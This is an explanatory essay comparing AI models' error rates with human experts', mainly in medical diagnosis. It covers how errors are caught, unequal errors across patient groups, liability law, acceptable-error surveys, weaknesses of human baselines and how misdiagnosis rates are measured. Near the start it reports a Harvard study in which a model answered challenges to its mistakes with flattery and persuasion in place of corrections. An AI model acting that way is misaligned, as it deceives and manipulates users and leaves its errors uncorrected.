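People probably catch a smaller share of models' errors than of human experts' errors. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a rival medical AI project, warned that a wrong answer is more dangerous the more fluent it is. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which management consultants challenged a model's mistakes, and the model responded with flattery and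 other persuasion techniques instead of corrections. Axios adds that people may stop checking altogether once models are right often enough. If so, people would catch a smaller share of errors as models made fewer of them, and the number of uncaught errors could stay the same or rise.

Training may not be enough to protect users from a model's errors. In a randomized trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial is good evidence that a model's errors mislead doctors, but weaker evidence that they do so more easily than a human's errors, because bad advice from a senior colleague might mislead doctors just as much.

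Shared errors make asking a second model a weaker safeguard. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to do so with high confidence, so neither the agreement nor the confidence would have warned a user. The sample is tiny. One comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and the excess agreement on them was not statistically significant.

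Human errors can be hard to notice too. A doctor who never thinks of a diagnosis leaves nothing in the record for a reviewer to question. With a model, a clinic can store everything it writes and have someone review it, or rerun old cases after an update, but those checks only help if the clinic carries them out.

### Errors that fall on different people

Suppose doctors miss 5% of serious illnesses in every group of patients. A model misses 3% among the 90% of patients who resemble its training data, and 15% among the rest. Its overall rate of 4.2% is lower than the doctors', but for a tenth of the patients it misses three times as many illnesses as a doctor would.

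Researchers often don't establish whether a model's errors are concentrated in particular groups of people. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, made this criticism of a study in which OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed 76 emergency patients more accurately than two physicians did. Nobody knew whether the model's errors were concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms, and a sample of 76 would have included too few of each to tell.

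Repeating the same errors across firms makes the problem worse, because the same people can lose out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms rank the same applicants and each interviews the top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. The total number of interviews is the same in every version, and only who gets them changes. Kim and colleagues note an argument that this can benefit applicants on average, since those who get offers have more choice, but applicants who get no interviews don't share that benefit.

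Human professionals also serve some groups worse than others, so a fair comparison would report human and model error rates for each group. A clinic can then use those rates to decide who sees which patients. In the invented example, sending the atypical patients to a doctor and the others to the model lowers the overall miss rate to 3.2%, better than either alone, and leaves nobody worse off. If no doctor is available, the clinic has to decide on grounds other than the error rates whether fewer misses overall justify more misses for some patients.

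### Who answers for the error

A doctor who makes a mistake isn't necessarily negligent. The patient has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused an injury. The standard is what a reasonably competent professional in the same field would have done. Under the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they act in line with a responsible body of medical opinion. Since *Bolitho* (1997), judges can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. American courts have traditionally relied on the customary practice of doctors in the field.

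The legal standard of care resembles an expert baseline, but it applies to what a doctor did in one case. A surgeon with the best record in the country is still liable for carelessly leaving a sponge inside a patient. The standard is also set by the reasonable professional, who is better than the average one, while measured error rates include the careless mistakes that the law condemns. A developer who shows that a model errs no more often than doctors hasn't shown that it meets the standard of care.

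Legal scholars disagree about how to extend the standard to AI. Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) comes closest to using human performance as the baseline. Makers of defective products can be liable even if they were careful, but Abbott proposes that when a maker can show that a computer is safer than a person, courts should judge the computer's actions as they would a person's. He also proposes that once computers are reliably safer, people should have to meet the computer's standard.

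*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) argues that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Andrew Selbst, 2020) argues that some victims may have no claim against anyone, because negligence depends on what a person could have foreseen and users often can't foresee when a model will fail. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) warns that malpractice law could eventually push hospitals to rely on machines alone, and argues that the law should keep doctors meaningfully involved.

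Faisal told the Science Media Centre that a consumer chatbot has "no liability when it's wrong". That is too strong if it means nobody can be liable, since people have sued chatbot developers over deaths and other harm, and the European Union's 2024 product liability directive explicitly covers software. But it fairly describes how things look to a user today, who has no licensed professional to report or confront. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), participants repeatedly asked for a clinician to review AI-generated summaries and for clear responsibility when something goes wrong.

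Defenders of models can answer that legislators can create accountability, for example by making developers or clinics pay for injuries. They can also point out that doctors often escape it. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) found that fewer than 2% of New York hospital patients injured by negligence filed a claim. If the purpose of accountability is to prevent and compensate injuries, a well-insured model with a lower harm rate could do better than the present system. Some people also think that victims are owed an explanation from a person who could have acted otherwise. A lower harm rate doesn't provide that explanation, but people who insist on it would have to say how many extra injuries they would accept in return.

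### How much safer people want machines to be

The public seems to hold machines to a higher standard. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies that asked 4,566 Americans about driverless cars. In the third, on average, people required a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers before they would ride with them, but required a driverless car to be safer than 79%.

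Only 11% of people in the study's first survey would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Even fewer would accept a human driver at that level, so this is not evidence of a double standard. It has more to do with how people see their own driving. In the second survey, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. People who learned about this bias rated themselves lower and demanded less of human drivers, but no less of the cars. The answers were hypothetical, and the third study dates from 2018, when few people had ever been in a driverless car.

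High demands can do harm by delaying a useful technology. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND report estimating that introducing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The cars would save those lives only if people were willing to ride in them.

A single failure can raise the same doubts among specialists. A hospital in Copenhagen introduced an AI program for diagnosing knee arthritis after validating it externally. According to a local expert, the program misdiagnosed the first patient. One error is almost no evidence about a program's error rate, but this one prompted Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues to write *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*

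*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) asked random samples of 500 Swedish physicians and 500 other adults how many mistakes an AI should be allowed to make. One scenario described a nurse who sorts patients with chest pain and correctly refers 84 of every 100 true emergencies. Physicians wanted an AI to catch 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also referred 66 of every 100 patients who didn't need a referral, and both groups wanted the AI to cut that to 50. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied.

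Unlike the car study, the survey asked only what people would require of an AI. The results show that people want AI to beat current care, but they don't establish a double standard, because respondents might have wanted better nurses too. The public also asked for two improvements that conflict. As Rasmus Arvidsson explained in University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, an AI can easily avoid missing any serious illness by reporting that everyone is sick.

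## The case for stricter measurement before any comparison

The question told the Swedish respondents exactly how often the nurse was right. In practice, somebody has to measure this, and some critics think researchers usually do it too badly to support claims about who makes fewer mistakes, though they don't object to comparing models with professionals.

Showing that a human baseline is weak undermines the claim that a model outperforms professionals, but it doesn't show that professionals outperform the model. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which is about tests of language understanding, found no real evidence that the models of the time were superhuman, but added that nobody could claim the opposite either.

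### What reviewers found

Wei and colleagues drew on research about AI evaluation and about measurement theory, which deals with how to turn something like skill into a number. They recommended how to design, carry out and report a human baseline, and used these recommendations as a checklist to review 115 baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, describes some common failings. Researchers test only a few people, or whoever is easy to recruit, give people and models different questions, and don't report the uncertainty in their results.

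A lack of advice is probably not the main cause. Three years before Wei and colleagues published their review, *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) described common pitfalls and proposed principles for avoiding them.

Many tests of language models have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed papers that introduce such tests and found 146 with a human baseline and 305 without. Developers' own reports are also incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models with the STREAM reporting standard and found that the developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

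*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say what resources the human participants could use and, if they have no human baseline, to explain why. It also asks them to justify summarizing the human results with any statistic other than the mean or the one they used for the model. For example, a developer who compared a model's average score with the worst human's score would have to justify that choice.

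### Choosing the experts

A researcher can make a model look better or worse, without changing any of its answers, by comparing it with different people. In each of the following tests, a model's score fell between two human scores. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave 50 difficult scans to radiologists and trainees, and the same group tested a newer model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, gave three models and two doctors 125 questions from a Chinese licensing exam in prenatal ultrasound. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which eight teams of mathematicians and students tried 23 very hard questions.

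| Test | Lower human score | Model score | Higher human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult scans | 45% (four trainees) | 51% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 83% (four radiologists) |
| Prenatal ultrasound exam | 80% (one mid-career doctor) | 84–86% (three models) | 90% (one chief physician) |
| Mathematics contest | 19% (average team) | 22% (OpenAI's o4-mini) | 35% (solved by at least one team) |

A journalist could truthfully report any of these rows as a win for AI or for people. Some leads are also tiny. On the mathematics questions, the model beat the average team by less than one question.

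The experts' field matters as much as their seniority. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected published human scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Experts in the relevant field scored 81% in one study and 70% in another that used experts recruited by OpenAI. A model that scored 75% would therefore be worse than the experts in the first study and better than those in the second. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, less than the 25% they could expect from guessing among four options. The test's makers had selected questions that most non-experts got wrong, which accounts for part of the gap between the groups.

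Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) found the same split between generalists and specialists in medicine when they pooled studies of now obsolete models in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*. The models did 16 percentage points worse than expert physicians. They did about as well as non-experts, but the uncertainty range was too wide to establish that the two were equal, running from 15 points in the models' favor to 16 points against them. Only 17 of the 83 studies compared models with physicians, and Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the 83 at high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets and unknown training data.

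Recruitment can skew a baseline even when every participant is qualified. Volunteers may be keener or more confident than their colleagues. The lawyers in a report on legal AI by the testing company Vals AI all came from one firm. Most participants in Epoch AI's contest came from Boston's mathematics community, which has few specialists in analysis, and no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields. The organizers partly made up for this by choosing questions that suited the participants.

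Pay and tools affect the result too. Epoch AI offered prizes of up to $1,000, paid the other participants $150, and let everyone use the internet but not generative AI. Guo's two doctors, like the physicians in the MAI-DxO study, had no reference materials. Unpaid experts without their usual tools will probably do worse than they would at work, which makes the model look better by comparison.

*SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, measures its human baseline more carefully than most studies. Experts answered questions in their own fields, each one twice, before and after reading background material. This gives a separate human baseline for each condition, although some of any improvement could come from seeing the question again.

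### One expert, the best expert or a panel

Five experts answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

*0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837*

A model that is right 78% of the time is more accurate than any one of these experts, at 70%, but less accurate than their majority vote, at 83.7%. A clinic where one doctor sees each patient should compare the model with a single expert, and a hospital where five specialists vote on each case should compare it with the majority vote.

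The panel's advantage shrinks if the experts find the same cases hard. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the cases and 30% of the time on the rest. Each expert still averages 70%, but the majority is now right only 78.6% of the time, almost the same as the model. Researchers can't calculate a panel's accuracy from its members' average scores alone, so those who want a panel baseline have to test a panel, or at least have several experts answer the same cases.

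The best expert's score partly reflects luck. If five experts each have a true accuracy of 70% and answer 50 questions, the top scorer will get about 77% on average. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that the uncertainty around a group's highest score is difficult to quantify. It proposes reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms, which also avoids picking a single "human level".

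Researchers sometimes use the best human result as the baseline to make the test harder for the model. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design machine-learning experiments. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two experts per task, and used only the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half the computing time. This is stronger evidence of the model's ability than a win over the average expert would have been.

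The most generous way to score a group of humans is to give them credit whenever any of them is right. In the yes-or-no example, at least one of the five experts is right 99.8% of the time, but that doesn't help a patient who doesn't know which one to believe. This scoring makes more sense in mathematics, where people can often check a solution once somebody has found it. Even so, the humans' 35% in Epoch AI's contest came from eight attempts at each question, while the model had one. Epoch AI estimated that the fair figure for the contest was between 20% and 30%.

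Epoch AI also estimated how the teams would have done on the full FrontierMath benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level questions. Adjusting for difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicted a score of 37% for o4-mini, which actually got 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjusted human scores are probably too high as well.

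### Experts and cases are both samples

If one expert gets 70% of 50 cases right, the usual 95% confidence interval is

*0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.70 ± 0.13*

If an expert gets 35 of 50 cases right, their long-run accuracy on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, so a model that scores 78% may be no better. With 500 cases, the margin of error falls from 13 points to four.

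Those extra cases tell researchers more about this expert, but nothing about other experts. A claim about "doctors" needs a sample of doctors as well as a sample of cases. When every expert answers every case, the standard error of their average score is roughly

*√(A/E + B/C + R/(E × C))*

where *E* is the number of experts, *C* is the number of cases, *A* measures how much experts differ in skill, *B* measures how much cases differ in difficulty, and *R* is the remaining variation. The margins below use invented but reasonable values (*A* = 0.005, *B* = 0.045, *R* = 0.16) for experts who average 70%.

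| Experts | Cases | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | ±9.9 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | ±6.2 points |
| 50 | 50 | ±6.4 points |
| 50 | 500 | ±2.7 points |

With only five experts, the margin of error is more than six points even with 5,000 cases. A common mistake is to treat the 250 answers in the first row as independent, which gives a margin of 5.7 points, only slightly more than half the correct one.

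A large expert pool has the opposite weakness if there are few cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence versus 263 pediatric clinicians for childhood exanthems* tested 156 specialists and 107 residents on 61 childhood rashes. The specialists' median score was 46, with a confidence interval of about 45 to 47. ChatGPT scored 53 and Gemini 50, both above the interval. But the interval accounts only for which specialists were tested, and the models might have done less well on a different 61 rashes. Gemini also did better than the typical specialist, but about a quarter of the specialists matched or beat it.

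The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro surpassed radiology trainees is weaker. Its score of 51% falls inside the trainees' confidence interval of 39% to 52%. Datta and colleagues averaged the four trainees' scores before calculating that interval, so it doesn't account for the chance that four other trainees would have done better. When they ran the model three more times with a setting that let it reason for longer, it averaged 57%, which is stronger evidence.

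The radiologists' 83% was so far ahead of every model that the small sample hardly matters. The same is true of parts of *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand data from industrial machines and at first had a baseline of one expert and 60 questions. On the two easier levels, the expert scored above 0.96 and the best model scored 0.68. But the hardest level the expert tried had only ten questions, and the expert got three exactly right, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

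With so few questions, the simple confidence interval formula can also be misleading. Most statistical advice on AI evaluation assumes large tests, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which uses simulations to recommend methods for tests with fewer than 100 items.

### Baselines graded by expertise

Some groups have responded to the vagueness of "human level" by dividing people or tasks into levels. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab sorted published human scores into average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts and top performers, with a separate category for committees. It then placed these categories on the same capability scale as language models. Domain experts ranked level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while committees of experts and top performers ranked above GPT-5, the strongest model in its data.

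These grades are based on very little data, with only two to four scores for most groups. The published list of top performers on technical tests includes a leading player of a geography game and a three-time gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medalist scored 90% on a test called MATH, and a computer science PhD student, listed as a skilled generalist, scored 40%. Both took questions of all levels, but the Policy Lab used their scores for the hardest level alone.

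When the Policy Lab included all 38 benchmarks in its data, average humans ranked above domain experts. The average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which people do well and models used to do badly, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. The Policy Lab therefore removed eight benchmarks from its main analysis. Such rankings make sense only when the groups have taken comparable tests, and in the published literature they often haven't.

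Romero and colleagues want to replace such groups with a scale based on the whole world's population. In the basic version, each step up the scale means a tenth as many people could answer the question. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they give a language model the results of an existing test and a description of who took it, and ask it to estimate how everyone else would have done. The best versions of this method predicted a full sample's results fairly accurately from those of a subgroup. That is encouraging, but predictions about people who have never taken any of these tests are harder to check, and it is awkward to have a language model estimate the baseline for judging language models.

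The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades tasks instead of people. Its cybersecurity tasks range from apprentice level to expert level, which typically requires more than ten years of experience. These levels are easier to interpret than a score of 2.54 on a capability scale, but they depend on the institute's judgment of how much experience each task takes.

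### Cost and delay

The main objection to stricter measurement is that recruiting experts takes months and costs a lot, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results come out. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt at a task cost an average of $9,123, compared with $282 for the best model. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the baseline cost about $219,000 for eight tasks. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its narrow cybersecurity tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

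Defenders of stricter measurement can reply that models go out of date much faster than human results do. Datta and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Pro about three months after GPT-5, using the same 50 private cases and the same scoring, without retesting any radiologists. The earlier human scores were still a good comparator because the cases and the scoring hadn't changed.

This works only while the cases stay secret and hard enough to tell good models apart. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that in 2026 the same laboratory introduced a version with 200 cases and a new comparison with radiologists. The best model had nearly caught up with the radiologists on accuracy alone, but the radiologists kept a clear lead, 989 points to 758, when the scoring penalized confident mistakes and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. A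 developer who relied on the old 83% would have missed both changes.

Researchers can meet some of the critics' demands with little extra work. They can report how many experts took part, how those experts were recruited and how uncertain the result is, or claim only that a model beat four particular trainees on 50 scans. Larger samples cost money, and $219,000 is a modest sum for a leading AI company but a large one for most university departments. If journals and regulators insisted on large expert pools without helping to pay for them, more of the baselines might come from companies that want their models to win.

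## How often doctors misdiagnose, and how the rate is measured

A developer who can't afford to test experts might instead use an error rate from ordinary medical practice. The most quoted rates lie between about 3% and 15%, but they measure different things. Some are shares of visits, some are shares of hospital admissions, and one is a share of all US adults in a year. The researchers were also looking for different kinds of failure.

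### What counts as a misdiagnosis

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with a fever and a headache. A doctor diagnoses flu and sends her home. The next day she returns with meningitis.

This is a diagnostic discrepancy, because her later diagnosis differs substantially from the first. It is probably also a diagnostic error, which the US National Academy of Medicine defines as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Neither term implies that anyone did something wrong, since her meningitis may have been undetectable on the first day.

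A missed opportunity is a narrower category. *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Singh and colleagues, 2015) requires evidence that someone could have acted differently at the time to reach the right diagnosis sooner. The woman's case would qualify if, say, the notes mentioned a stiff neck and nobody followed it up. Even then, the doctor may not be at fault, because the definition includes opportunities that the health system or the patient missed.

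These categories overlap only partly. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss trial that flagged patients whose diagnosis changed, who needed unexpected care or who died. Reviewers found a missed opportunity in 54% of the flagged patients and 4% of the others.

### How researchers find the errors

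In a record review, doctors read old case notes and judge whether a colleague made a mistake. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) reports a record review at 21 general practices in England. At each practice, two general practitioners independently reviewed 100 randomly chosen adult consultations, reading each patient's notes from at least three months before the consultation to at least nine months after. They rated each new diagnosis on a six-point scale from clearly accurate to certainly a missed opportunity, then met to discuss every case that either had flagged.

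Record review can undercount or overcount misdiagnoses. If a doctor never asked about a symptom, the notes won't mention it, and the reviewer may not notice the error. Reviewers also know the eventual diagnosis, and the resulting hindsight bias makes them too severe. A passing remark about weight loss looks like an obvious clue to someone who has just read that the patient was diagnosed with cancer six months later.

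Reviewers also disagree about which cases contain a mistake. Working alone, the two English reviewers flagged 207 consultations between them, but both flagged only 35 of these. The study could therefore have reported a rate of 1.7% (both reviewers) or 10% (either reviewer). After discussion, they agreed that 89 consultations (4.3%) contained a mistake, but they considered the mistake likely or certain in only 32 (1.6% of all consultations). Their agreement on mistakes did not improve with practice, falling from 20% in the first half of the sessions to 13% in the second.

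An autopsy gives a much firmer answer about what was wrong with the patient. Researchers compare the pathologist's findings with the diagnosis in the medical record. But autopsies cover only patients who died, and most misdiagnosed patients survive. Doctors are also more likely to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them, which pushes the rate up. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022) cites an estimate that tries to correct for this selection effect. If a modern US hospital autopsied everyone who died there, it would find a major missed diagnosis in an estimated 8.4% of them.

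Malpractice claims come with detailed files, which researchers sort by disease, cause and severity of injury. The files help show which misdiagnoses do the most damage. Researchers can't calculate an error rate from them, because they don't count the patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly, and very few injured patients file a claim, as the New York study mentioned earlier found.

Claims also overrepresent mistakes that leave evidence. Missed fractures top the lists, partly because anyone can look at the X-ray again. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that each year US emergency departments probably miss about 20,000 fractures and more than 800,000 cases of benign inner-ear disease, which doesn't appear in any of the top-ten lists.

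Insurance data allow much larger studies. Lin and colleagues, for example, started with hospital admissions and looked back for recent emergency visits. (Researchers can also start with a symptom, such as dizziness, and look forward for admissions.) Lin and colleagues got their 3.2% by subtracting 1.2% from a raw rate of 4.5%, with the small discrepancy due to rounding. The 1.2% was the share of similar people who had visited an emergency department shortly before a randomly chosen date.

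This method misses people who got better on their own or died at home. Two studies at the same pair of Ottawa hospitals suggest how much this lowers the measured rate. Researchers found injuries from misdiagnosis in 0.11% of visits when they relied mainly on patients returning within a week, and in 2.0% when they telephoned patients two weeks later. Some of this gap may arise because the telephone study recruited only from the areas for more urgent cases.

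Finally, researchers can compare the emergency department's diagnosis with the diagnosis at discharge from hospital. This catches errors that nobody complained about, but it tends to overcount, because illnesses develop and hospital doctors have days to run tests. The later diagnosis can also be wrong. Newman-Toker and colleagues describe a Swiss study of patients with vague symptoms in which hospital teams corrected 9% of the emergency diagnoses and changed another 4% from right to wrong.

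The harm from misdiagnosis is harder to measure than the error rate. Lin and colleagues found that 25% of patients with a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, died within 30 days if an emergency department had first sent them home, compared with 36% of those admitted straight away. The patients sent home died less often because doctors are more likely to miss mild bleeds, which are less likely to kill. Studies that don't adjust for how ill patients were at the start can make misdiagnosis look harmless or even beneficial.

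### One adult in twenty

The best-known outpatient figure is that 5.08% of US adults, or about 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error each year. Hardeep Singh and colleagues calculated it in 2014 by combining three of their earlier studies, all of which defined errors as missed opportunities for diagnosis and confirmed them by record review. One study searched primary care records for unusual patterns of return visits, another looked for warning signs of colorectal cancer that nobody had followed up, and the third examined consecutive cases of lung cancer.

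According to Healio's *One in 20 US adults affected by erroneous outpatient diagnoses* (2014), the lung cancer study found 127 errors in 587 cases. That is 21.6% of the patients with lung cancer, but only 0.013% of the general population per year. Lung and colorectal cancer are both rare, so nearly all of the 5% overall error rate must come from the primary care study. Singh's team thought that about half of the errors could cause harm, but this estimate doesn't measure how many did.

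It is easy to apply an error rate to the wrong denominator. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* takes a diagnostic error rate of 5% to 20%, based on autopsies and expert opinion, and multiplies it by the 1.3 billion health care visits Americans make each year to get 65 to 260 million errors. Even the low end is five times Singh's total. An autopsy rate is a share of deaths, so multiplying it by visits doesn't produce a meaningful number.

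### The emergency department estimate

Newman-Toker and colleagues conducted a much larger review, commissioned by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They estimated that 5.7% of emergency department visits involve a diagnostic error, and that these errors cause a preventable injury in 2.0% of all visits and death or permanent disability in 0.3%. At 130 million US visits a year, this comes to 7.4 million errors and about 370,000 serious injuries, including 250,000 deaths.

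The review includes 279 studies, but its overall rates come mainly from three small ones, all at university hospitals outside the US.

- **Spain, 2004.** Out of 32,523 patients whom one emergency department saw in four months, 250 came back unexpectedly within 72 hours, and reviewers found a diagnostic error in 20% of them. They also checked 250 patients who hadn't come back and found errors in 4%, which is ten people. Since hardly anyone came back, the combined rate is 4.1%.
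- **Switzerland, published in 2019.** Researchers compared the first and final diagnoses of 755 patients admitted to hospital. The two differed in 42% of cases, and the difference was clinically meaningful in 12.3%. The Swiss researchers declined to call these errors. The review counts them as errors because they meet the National Academy's definition.
- **Canada, 2004.** This is the Ottawa telephone study. Of 503 patients, ten had a preventable injury from a misdiagnosis. One of the ten died, of a tear in the aorta, and another was left with a permanent disability.

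Lin and colleagues refer to four small studies. The fourth one they cite is an analysis of British incident reports, which can't supply an error rate because it has no denominator. Newman-Toker's team used it mainly to rank diseases, and also as a check on how many serious injuries are fatal.

The 5.7% is a weighted average of the Spanish and Swiss rates, and it implies that about a fifth of emergency patients are admitted to hospital. Elsewhere the review puts the US share at 12.4%. With that weight, the average is

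*0.876 × 4.1% + 0.124 × 12.3% = 5.1%*

This is well within the published confidence interval of 4.4% to 7.1%, but it would remove about 750,000 errors from the national total.

The death rate is much less certain because it is based on one death among 503 patients. That is a rate of 0.2%, with a confidence interval from 0.005% to 1.1%, or 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year when applied to 130 million visits. Newman-Toker and colleagues considered this interval implausibly wide and replaced it with a range of 0.1% to 0.4%, based on other evidence.

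### What the emergency physicians objected to

Ten emergency medicine organizations signed a letter protesting the review, according to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*. The letter, which appears in AAEM's *AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, called the review's conclusions "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous". According to ABEM's *Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors*, the organizations accepted that emergency diagnosis could improve, but argued that the review criticized a standard of care designed to stabilize patients before anyone knows what is wrong with them. This is a fair point about definitions, since a doctor who rules out a heart attack and sends someone home with "chest pain, cause unknown" may have done the job well.

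Most of the anger was about the estimate of deaths. In MDedge's *Emergency physicians take issue with AHRQ errors report*, the physician Glatter complained that the review had extrapolated 250,000 deaths from a single death in Canada in 2004. Another physician, Bivens, pointed out that the estimate implies 50 deaths a year from misdiagnosis at an average emergency department, which he thought was far too many (Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician accuses AHRQ of deeply flawed analysis in patient safety research*). Before publication, one of the review's expert panelists had called the national extrapolation a "fatal flaw" and asked the authors to remove it, according to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy*.

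Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* quotes the authors' reply that two independent, high-quality studies supported a death rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, and that deaths in 0.2% of visits would make up 6.7% of all deaths following an emergency visit, in line with autopsy studies. It also quotes a critic, Panthagani, who said she had already dealt with those two studies.

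The supporting evidence is weaker than the reply suggests. In the Swiss study, 8.6% of misdiagnosed patients died, compared with 3.8% of the others. If misdiagnosis caused the whole difference, which the study can't establish, deaths from misdiagnosis among admitted patients would come to 0.07% of all US emergency visits, or roughly 95,000 a year. The authors needed the Spanish data on discharged patients to raise this to 0.2%. They also cite a Medicare figure of 0.12% for deaths within a week of being sent home, but that counts deaths from every cause among people over 65. The autopsy figure of 8.4% combines missed diagnoses that may have caused deaths with others that didn't affect survival.

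None of this shows that the true death rate is low. Studies that rely on return visits report much lower rates, but they miss most errors. If the Spanish sample is representative, 96% of that hospital's diagnostic errors were in patients who never came back. The 5.7% error rate is a reasonable rough estimate, because it doesn't depend on the Canadian death and is close to what researchers have found in primary care. The death rate is closer to a guess. The review calls for rigorous US studies to confirm both rates.

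Newman-Toker and different colleagues later estimated serious harm across all of US health care in *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA* (2023). They multiplied the number of new cases of 15 dangerous diseases each year by published rates of misdiagnosis and serious harm, then scaled the result up to all diseases. They estimated that about 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because of a misdiagnosis, with a plausible range of roughly 600,000 to 1 million. For the main dangerous diseases, they put the error rate at 11% of cases and the serious harm rate at 4.4%. This estimate doesn't start from one death in Ottawa, but weaknesses in any of the studies that supplied the rates also weaken the estimate.

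### Newer studies

Recent studies of emergency and hospital patients report higher rates, mostly because they count sicker patients or use looser definitions.

Marcin and colleagues followed 1,204 Swiss emergency patients for 14 days and found a discrepancy in 8.4%. They assumed the diagnosis was right for 303 patients who had no further care on record. Without those patients, the rate is about 11%. Two physicians rated the cases. They agreed only moderately in a test on 100 cases (a kappa of 0.4), and then only one of them rated each remaining case.

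*Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) found discrepancies in 10.1% of 515 patients admitted to general medical wards at another Swiss hospital. The study excluded complications that arose in hospital and diagnoses that nobody could reasonably have made at the start. It is a narrow baseline for doctors in general, because its 44 physicians were 28 years old on average and five of them contributed half the cases.

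Fujimori, Ohta and Sano (2023), in *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors*, reported errors in 13.1% of 924 emergency patients whom a small-town hospital admitted or transferred. They counted any changed or absent diagnosis as an error and excluded patients whose diagnosis was clear from the start, which must have raised the rate. The hospital also had no emergency physicians, so radiologists and dermatologists took turns in the emergency room.

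The highest of these rates, 15%, comes from a review of hospital records. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) reports diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients. Forty-three of those with errors suffered some harm, and five suffered major harm.

| Source | Who was counted | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Older Americans admitted with ten dangerous conditions | An emergency department sent them home in the previous nine days, minus background visits | 3.2% |
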